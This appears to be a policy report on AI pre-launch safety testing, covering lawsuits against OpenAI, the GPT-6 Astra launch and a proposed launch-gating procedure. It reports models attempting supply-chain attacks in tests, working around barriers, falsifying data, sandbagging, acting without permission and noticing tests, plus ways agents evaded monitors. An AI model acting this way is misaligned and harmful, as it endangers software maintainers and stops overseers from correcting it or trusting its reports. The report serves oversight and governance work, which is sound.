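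On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer laws. The states filed separately but coordinated their complaints, in which Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the suits are not the result of eight independent investigations. The states allege that OpenAI misled users into believing that ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*), and they want civil penalties and orders to stop misleading safety claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them.

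Oregon followed on 17 November with a suit for at least $2.035 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) describes how the state uses an outside evaluation against the company. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 200 messages that needed a crisis response. The chatbot offered no source of help in 25% of cases. The group had rated the product an "unacceptable risk" in October, so a developer that advertises favourable outside tests may have to explain why it disregarded this one.

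The FTC could apply similar rules nationally. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, which it confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an anonymous source quoted by Axios, adds that the demands cover incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and that the FTC plans to question top executives.

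Under the FTC's long-standing policy, advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so the date of a test matters legally. For example, METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o after its launch, so their assessments could support a later safety claim but not one that OpenAI made on launch day.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed more directly at frontier developers. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The largest developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Chief executives who sincerely expected a pass could use that defence if their statements were also reasonable.

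SB 53 has limited reach. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage, so a false claim about how a chatbot treats suicidal users would usually fall outside it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Oregon is demanding about 2,000 times that amount. For a large developer, the publicity and the documents uncovered in a case would probably matter more than the fine.

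### What a stock-market listing changes

The states sued OpenAI as it was preparing to list its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Private companies are already forbidden to defraud their investors, but a listing lets more people sue and makes some claims easier to prove. A company that offers shares to the public has to file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If it contains a materially false or misleading statement, buyers can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company knew the statement was false or misleading. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot use that defense.

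Vague claims, such as that safety is central to a company's mission, rarely lead to liability. More specific opinions carry more risk. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. A developer might write in its registration statement that it believes its safety testing is adequate. If it had fixed its launch dates before testing and had never tested the product's main use, investors could argue that it should have disclosed those facts.

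An outside evaluation could help directors show that they had looked into a model's safety. But if a company presents the evaluator in its registration statement as an expert whose report supports its claims, the evaluator must consent in writing and can also become liable. An institute that refuses to call any model "safe" is unlikely to consent.

### Does the risk of lawsuits discourage testing?

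If a failed test can prove that a company knew its model was dangerous, the company might prefer not to run the test. The earlier example, in which a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, shows when this makes sense. Suppose that a dangerous launch causes a loss of 20, of which the company normally bears 0.5 and strangers bear the rest, but that courts make the company bear 5 if it launched after a failed test.

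If the company launches without testing, it gains 0.85 on average. If it runs the full test and holds back every model that fails, it gains 0.845 on average, because some safe models also fail and it loses their sales. It therefore does slightly better by not testing, even if the test is free. But testing is far better when everyone's losses are counted, as the earlier calculation showed.

If the test cost nothing, a penalty of just over 0.005 for launching without it would reverse the company's choice. So would making the company pay the full loss of 20 whether or not it knew of the danger. Under that rule, the company would hold the model back if it could not test it, and would gain 0.455 from testing. The company has an incentive to stay ignorant because the penalty for launching a model it knows is dangerous is heavier than the penalty for launching one it hasn't tested.

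Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, ask whether companies should have to disclose what they learn. In their model, companies subject to negligence rules investigate more when they may keep unfavourable results to themselves, and the value of this extra investigation can outweigh the benefit of forcing them to inform customers. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference because the company pays for the harm either way. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect how much developers test, as well as who wins the current suits.

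Lawsuits may discourage companies from being candid about their tests more than from running them. Edelson PC took its comparison of scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. It also presents a company representative's remark that the GPT-4o tests were "squeezed" as an admission, although he was defending the tests. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less, but withholding information is also risky, since the states accuse the company of failing to tell users about risks. OpenAI has kept publishing system cards since the suits began, though outsiders cannot tell whether the newer cards leave out more.

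### What lawyers can keep private

A company can also try to keep adverse findings confidential by having its lawyers commission the evaluation. In American law, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The related work-product rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Both rules can be useful, since executives may be more willing to investigate a serious fault if they can first discuss it frankly with counsel.

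Neither rule makes the facts secret. If a model gave dangerous advice in a test, opponents can question the tester under oath about what happened, even if they cannot read her memo to the company's lawyer. But they have to know that the test took place. A company that cites part of a privileged report in its defence may also have to hand over the rest, because courts generally do not let a party use the favourable part and withhold the others.

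Sending routine work through a law firm may not protect it either. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers hire the security company Mandiant to investigate, and later argued that the report was protected work product. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

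By the same reasoning, a developer would struggle to claim work-product protection for tests that its published framework requires before every launch. It would have a better claim for a special investigation that its lawyers ordered after a complaint or an injury. A system card could therefore cover every routine test and still leave out the company's most worrying findings. A board member or an embedded evaluator can ask whether lawyers have commissioned any other tests of the model, and whether the people deciding on the launch have seen the results.

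## The checks applied to one launch: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and so the first to fall under the strictest rules in its framework. OpenAI published much of what it was finding in the four weeks before the launch, so this launch is easier to reconstruct than most.

Most of the dates below come from four of OpenAI's own publications: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the rollout. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists its own account of its tests under 28 September.

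| When (2026) | What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | OpenAI |
| Night of 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out the Critical level | OpenAI |
| 7 August | It announces this, pauses Astra work that does not meet new security rules, and promises outside tests | OpenAI |
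| 18 August | It writes that the break-in and the early Astra results have made better safeguards more urgent | OpenAI |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused | OpenAI |
| 1 September | It declares Astra Critical, calls the safeguards sufficient and promises a release "soon" | OpenAI |
| Before 3 September, exact dates unknown | Outside organisations test Astra | OpenAI |
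| 3 September | The rollout begins with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI publishes the system card | Axios and OpenAI |
| 9 September | OpenAI adds warnings about the limits of its alignment tests to the card | OpenAI |
| 28 September | The British institute publishes its own account | AISI |

### When OpenAI had the British results

The institute published its account 25 days after the launch, but OpenAI had already summarised the main findings in the system card. OpenAI's log of later changes lists no edit to that summary, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* was discussing the findings by 8 September. OpenAI therefore knew of them by 3 September at the latest, though nobody has published the date the institute sent them.

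The institute had placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In some runs, Astra abandoned its assigned target and attempted a supply chain attack, trying to plant harmful code in software that other people maintain. OpenAI reports in the card that this happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

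Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the institute later published rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Neither source explains the gap between 12% and 29.2%. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the higher figure may include later runs or count attacks differently. OpenAI knew before the launch that Astra behaved this way, but may not have known that Astra did so more than four times as often as Sol.

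### Could a result have mattered?

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says the safeguards for such a model are meant to keep criminals from using it for serious attacks and to contain harmful actions it takes by itself.

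OpenAI worded the definition of Critical almost identically on 7 August, 1 September and 3 September, so it did not move that threshold after seeing its results. It was rewriting the framework that summer, but neither *Path to Astra* nor the card announces a new version.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August it paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules. If those rules were the safeguards it had promised to specify, a partial pause was enough. OpenAI has not said that they were, and at that point it had said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

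The August results did change OpenAI's plans. Axios reports that the company slowed Astra's release to add safety testing once it thought the model might be Critical. Waiting was a realistic option. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, and later that September it held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after bad internal results.

OpenAI has not published what result would have stopped Astra's launch. It judged, without giving a number, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It came closest to setting a limit when it discussed the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that its monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's. OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment. It did not state the limit, and it accepted the latest decline in the same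 document.

### When did OpenAI commit to the launch?

On 7 August, OpenAI called Astra an upcoming model and said it was testing whether its safeguards were fit for deployment, so it was already planning a release. It made its first public commitment on 1 September but declined to give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A bad result on 2 September would have forced OpenAI to retract a public judgment about safety, but not to miss an announced launch date.

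Some tests were unfinished when OpenAI made that judgment. *Path to Astra* described a new round of internal attacks on the safeguards as still under way, and two days later the card reported that round as done. The earlier rounds may have been enough to support the conclusion, but anyone who found a serious weakness in the new one would have had to contradict their employer's announcement.

Outside testers had even less time. A tester who started on Monday 10 August, the first working day after OpenAI promised outside tests, would have had 18 working days before the launch, two fewer than the European code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days in total. The British institute reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it could not finish testing whether Astra evades monitors while working as an agent.

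On launch day, the institute also did not yet know whether Astra had attacked only because it thought the targets were fake. Astra had often remarked that its surroundings might be simulated. The answer would have shown how seriously to take the 12%, and OpenAI could have waited for it. The staged rollout left some time to react, but paying subscribers were due to get Astra "in the coming days".

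Other evidence supporting OpenAI's decision to call Astra Critical appeared only about three months after the launch. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra took over the institute's simulated company network in all 11 runs it completed, although a set-up error gave it a head start. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

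An outsider can say that OpenAI had committed itself by 1 September, but not how much earlier, because the internal launch calendar and any agreements with the first customers are not public.

### What did the testers test?

The tests behind the Critical rating were demanding. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system in a laboratory, without hints. After finding that the browser lacked some of its usual protections, they had Astra try again on the official release, and it succeeded. Astra also scored 100% on a public benchmark. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the benchmark's software flaws from training, so the company built a new version of the benchmark from more recently disclosed flaws.

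Tests by the outside company Irregular gave OpenAI a possible argument for a lower rating, because Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did solve 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. OpenAI still chose the stricter rating, Critical. That rating also advertises the model's power, but it brought duties and delays that a company looking only for a pass would have avoided.

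The evidence is more mixed for the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, the company calls Astra "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". Its own tests support this, but the British one points the other way:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Who reports it |
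|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Tried to work around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% | OpenAI |
| Attacked planted, off-limits systems during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Drew a serious misbehaviour flag in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags | OpenAI |
| Completed a simulated supply chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | Help Net Security |

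OpenAI built the test with planted systems after the Hugging Face break-in, and says it did not train Astra specifically to pass it. The institute based its test on other incidents, in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Astra seems to have improved on the kind of failure OpenAI already knew about and become worse on one the institute looked for. The launch-day overview did not warn readers that seeing no failures in OpenAI's tests "does not establish reliability across settings"; OpenAI added that to the card on 9 September.

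The fall from 73 flags to 34 may partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks largely by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. The result for the planted systems does not have this weakness, because testers could see whether the model had attacked.

Apollo's work also gave little support to either side. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

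The British institute ran its test with Astra's cyber classifiers off, but customers get the model with filters that OpenAI designed to block such attacks. The obvious next test was to repeat the scenario with the safeguards on, but OpenAI does not report one in the card. The nearest evidence is encouraging. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted systems, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and actions caught every successful attack.

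Monitors did much worse when OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a coding test and hide it. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught only 2.1% of these cases, and the company concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. That weakens every result in which Astra scored safely below a threshold, including those for biology and AI research. However, OpenAI did not find the model doing this without being told to.

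OpenAI replaced two of its three biology tests for the Critical level with three new ones, and consulted 14 outside experts about the limits for the new tests. It says it began this work before testing Astra. Astra also scored below the limits on the retired tests, so the change is not why it avoided a Critical rating.

### Who commissioned the work?

OpenAI arranged the outside tests and reported their results in its own card. The terms it disclosed vary a good deal:

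| Evaluator | What it tested | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage of safety research, skills useful for evading monitors | Limited time; also published its own account |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version for three days, two of them with the model's reasoning visible |
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Closed environments without public internet access |
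| SecureBio | Biological abilities and safeguards | Versions with and without safeguards |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other material | A version with safeguards on |
| Four unnamed private organisations | Ways round the safeguards | Feedback on which safeguard had blocked them; longstanding relationships with OpenAI |

The British institute has the strongest claim to independence because it is a government body and published an unwelcome finding under its own name. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary.

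OpenAI had promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and safety organisations. The main text of the card reports no test of Astra by the American centre or METR, which had both tested earlier OpenAI models. They may have declined, lacked time, or done work that remains unpublished. The card also omits evaluators' fees and publication terms, so readers cannot tell whether any evaluator gave up the right to object publicly.

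By OpenAI's criteria, the four unnamed organisations found no serious way around the safeguards. OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get help with attacks, and its engineers then added protections. Those searches had access to Astra's reasoning and the secret rules behind the safeguards, which outsiders normally cannot see. The two groups may have counted differently, but the contrast suggests that the outsiders found nothing serious partly because they lacked this access.

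### What happened to the adverse results?

The finding that Astra might be Critical had the clearest effects. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use, and introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. It also began monitoring customers' tasks, which it can now pause or end, and admitted that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These measures cost money and annoy users, so they are better evidence than a promise would be.

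Most of the limits on hacking help existed before anyone rated Astra Critical, so they are weaker evidence that the rating affected the launch than they first appear. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version blocks the creation of attacks. According to OpenAI, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% for the version meant for approved defenders. But Sol's standard version had completed only 5%. Access to the advanced version changed more, as OpenAI gave it first to a small group of testers.

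OpenAI prominently disclosed the decline in monitoring in its launch-day overview. It said it was confident about releasing Astra anyway because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. OpenAI was therefore relying on those tests to make up for a weaker safeguard, but the British finding cast doubt on that conclusion about Astra.

That finding is in the body of the card but not among the overview's seven main points, and OpenAI does not say in the card that it changed anything in response. Clearer instructions almost eliminated the attacks, the simulation may have provoked them, and the public version has extra safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably have cited these as reasons for launching despite the finding, but it did not. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation before the launch, but OpenAI has not disclosed the recommendation's date,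 any conditions attached to it, or whether anyone disagreed.

### A graded judgment

The cybersecurity tests very likely shaped the launch. They led to pauses, a delay and new safeguards, and OpenAI accepted a rating that made its own task harder. A serious failure of the safeguards in August would more likely than not have delayed Astra further, since the company had already shown it would wait.

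The British and Apollo findings probably could not have changed the launch, because the evaluators had so little time and the institute's follow-up work was still running when the rollout began. The charge of safety-washing is weak against the launch as a whole, but stronger against OpenAI's use of its alignment tests to justify releasing a model that it could monitor less well. However, there is no proof that OpenAI would have ignored bad scores on those tests.

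The following documents would settle most of what remains:

- OpenAI's launch calendar from July onwards, with its commitments to the first customers. These would show whether 3 September was a target before the safeguards were ready.
- Any statement, written before the final tests, of which results would have postponed the release.
- The full Safeguards Report and the advisory group's recommendation, with dates, conditions and dissents.
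- The institute's first report to OpenAI on the supply chain attacks, and the company's reply. If OpenAI received it in August and discussed a delay, the finding had a real chance to matter.
- The contracts with outside evaluators, including any whose work does not appear in the card.

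## Setting up an evaluation that can stop a launch

OpenAI has not said which test results would have postponed GPT-6 Astra. A company can specify in writing, before testing starts, which results would postpone a launch, but executives have many ways around a written rule, so the rule needs other measures to support it. The procedure below is for a company's managers or board. No company appears to have tried all of it, and the evidence for its parts comes mostly from single incidents, older industries and arithmetic.

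### Before testing

Developers should write the decision rule before they run the tests. For each test, the rule should state which results allow a full launch, which allow only a restricted release, and which stop the launch. It should also state what happens if the results are inconclusive. This prevents executives from deciding afterwards that almost any score is acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' policies that already set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. Someone still has to judge what "insufficient" means, so the rule should use numbers where possible.

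The numbers depend on how many times the company runs the test. Suppose it wants to catch any model that gives a harmful reply in 1% of conversations. It could hold 300 conversations and allow no harmful replies. A model with a 1% failure rate would then pass only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). However, a much safer model with a 0.2% failure rate would fail 45% of the time, and executives would soon lose patience with the rule. A larger test can allow a few failures. If the company holds 1,000 conversations and allows up to four harmful ones, a model with failure rate p passes with probability:

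P(pass) = Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(1000, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of 1,000. The model with the 1% failure rate now passes about 3% of the time, and the safer one about 95%. The larger test costs more than three times as much, but it rarely blocks a good model. The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, so a thousand variations on one script would tell the company much less.

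A company can also require the new model to do no worse than the one it replaces. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling the Wall Street Journal that the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. The cancelled model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This comparison avoids having to agree on an absolute measure of safety, but if the old model was dangerous, an equally dangerous new one will pass.

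Executives can make a decision rule meaningless by setting limits that any model would meet. Testers can check for this by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the model fails the evaluation. A strict rule will also sometimes lead to the wrong decision when testers learn something nobody expected, so the board should be able to depart from the rule, provided that it publishes its reasons.

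The evaluation also needs a minimum test period that moves the launch date if the model arrives late. This prevents a repeat of GPT-4o's testing, when testers had one week before a fixed launch date. Going by the European code of practice, 20 working days is a reasonable minimum for most tests. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that American officials made a similar request, asking developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, before subtracting holidays.

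The main drawbacks are lost sales and the risk that a competitor launches first. Sales staff can't promise customers a firm date, so contracts should make delivery conditional on the safety review. A company can get around the rule by delivering an early checkpoint on time and continuing to train the model, or by making testers wait for passwords. The testing period should start only when testers have the final model and working access, and any later change to the model should restart the tests it affects.

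The remaining step before testing is to agree on the scope with someone whose pay and standing do not depend on the launch date, such as the head of safety or an outside evaluator. That person can start with each use the company plans to advertise and ask how it might hurt someone, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient harm. OpenAI has accepted part of this idea. It said in September 2026 that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

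A broader scope takes longer and costs more, and a cautious tester can always think of another test, so the company may need to set a budget. The arrangement achieves little if the person who agrees the scope reports to the head of the product. It also fails if the company adds features afterwards without adding tests for them.

### During testing

Testers should get two variants of the most capable version of the model, one with its safeguards on and one that almost never refuses, both with the tools customers will have. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the tests failed to bring out what the model can do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work.

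A model that never refuses would be valuable to a thief, so testers may have to work on the company's premises and machines. A company can undermine even full access by limiting how much testers can use the model. Testers who can send only a few hundred messages a day cannot finish 1,000 long conversations in a month. The decision rule should therefore include a usage allowance large enough for the planned tests.

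An evaluation that can stop a launch needs a record of every run, including the model version, settings, start time, result and, if anyone stopped the run, the reason. This record exposes a company that repeats a test until the model passes. In the earlier calculation, allowing three attempts at a good test made a pass useless as grounds for launching. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has suggested storing transcripts of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

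Such storage does not help if the original record is wrong. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because software had reset or runs had ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents used techniques that disguised which commands they ran. The company should therefore use a system that the agent does not control to record what the agent does.

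Reading the records also costs money. METR and Redwood spent roughly $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. A company can still hide failed attempts by calling them practice, so the log should include every test of the final model, whatever the company calls it.

### After testing

The board's safety committee and the executives should receive the testers' report at the same time. Managers can add comments but should not edit it. In the variation on the 14 May launch, a tester recommended a delay, but her manager's summary left this out. Sending the full report to both groups would have prevented that. Charnock and colleagues propose a slower route for embedded evaluators, who would first report to a senior employee responsible for safety and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board. That suits a long assessment, but before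 a launch, a manager who holds a finding for a week may decide whether the launch goes ahead.

Directors will need time to read the report and probably an independent expert to explain it. The rule should guarantee them a few working days with the report, because an executive could otherwise make the route useless by delivering 200 pages the night before the meeting.

A company can ask every reviewer to write down their view before the meeting, so that nobody simply follows the chief executive. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety documentation for training include dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. The practice takes little time, but written doubts may later help someone suing the company, so lawyers may discourage them.

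Staff also need to know what they can say without losing their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, write that their dismissal has left colleagues unsure what they may say. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accuses the three of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. An OpenAI research manager said the company does not fire people for raising concerns. Whoever is right, a company can reduce this uncertainty by writing down in advance what staff may tell which outsiders.

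At least one person who does not own the launch should have the authority to delay it alone. Otherwise, executives can read every warning and launch anyway. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs go further, recommending that several senior managers review the safety documentation and that each have a veto, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. In October, American security and standards agencies published weaker advice that companies should start or resume training, evaluations or deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This makes leaders responsible for the decision, but a leader who is easily satisfied can still approve a risky launch.

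Adding vetoes stops more dangerous launches but also delays more safe ones. Suppose each reviewer would stop half of all dangerous launches and one safe launch in ten. If three reviewers judge independently and any of them can stop a launch, they will stop 87.5% of dangerous launches and 27% of safe ones. Colleagues who read the same report will agree more often than independent reviewers would, so a third veto probably adds less protection. A reasonable compromise is to let one person impose a short delay and let the board's committee decide whether to extend it. Only the committee should be able to hire or dismiss that person, because a chief executive could appoint someone who never objects or fire someone who does.

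Finally, the company should fix the publication date in advance and publish even if it cancels the launch. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o after the launch, so readers could not easily tell which results had come before it. A fixed date also makes it harder to hide an evaluation that went badly. Publishing can help attackers, so the company may need to withhold details until it has repaired a fault. To stop it from using this exception to hide embarrassing findings, evaluators should say whether anything it removed affects their conclusions.

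### Embedded evaluators

Most of these steps depend on the company being honest about what it did. An embedded evaluator could check, for example, that testers received the final model and that the log contains every run.

The first trial at a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. The tester found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the monitors ignored it. The monitors also missed subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task. Anthropic fixed the subagent fault within 24 hours of METR finding it. METR thought the setting fault would have been hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so outsiders testing only the model would probably have missed it.

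In July and August, METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation. They planned two days on site and needed six. They could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. Neither visit was about a launch, so they show that embedded evaluators can find or explain serious faults, but not that a company would delay a product because of them.

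In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before reached their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports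 from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and redacted only confidential information.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The objection is reasonable because Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee if it fell out with Anthropic, but this does not show that Faculty will soften its findings. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

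OpenAI signed agreements with its first four embedded evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out some of the terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something it cannot establish independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

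Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. He is probably right about access, since OpenAI says assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on the assessment. The first assessments also focus on training and internal use, so they may have little influence on a product launch.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. That timetable is too slow for a launch like GPT-6 Astra's, which came 27 days after OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical. A board should also ask for a short report before each launch on whether the company has followed its decision rule.

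An evaluator who spends years inside a company may come to share its views, or hope to work there, and so become less critical. This is known as capture. Charnock and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Evaluators could change places between assessments. This limits friendships, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems.
- They could wait before joining a developer they have assessed. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year, but a similar rule might put off good candidates.
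- They could disclose financial, professional and personal ties. This costs little but leaves those ties in place.
- Colleagues who do not work inside the company could review the findings. They would be less attached to its staff, but would know less about its systems.

Other industries show that long-term access is practical. At least two government inspectors are based at each American nuclear plant, and bank examiners are continuously present at the largest banks. But these inspectors and examiners work for regulators with legal powers, whereas an AI developer can end a voluntary arrangement. As in the Gujarat experiment, evaluators would probably be freer to criticise if someone other than the developer chose and paid them.

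Charnock and colleagues discuss a contract with an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. More developers might agree to an assessment with such a clause, but they could then suppress the results that readers most need. A board that wants the assessment to be an effective check should refuse the clause.

### Audits that state their depth

A company can call both a week of outside tests and a year-long investigation an "independent audit". Grading audits would make it harder to use the same label for both. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of AI companies. He and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At AAL-4, they would check continuously,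 using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

In this kind of audit, auditors use non-public information to check a company's safety claims and examine its practices, so it covers more than a test of one model. The most useful question for a board might be whether the company followed its own decision rule at its last few launches. Auditors could answer it by comparing the signed rule with the log, the dates and the published results, without deciding whether each model was safe.

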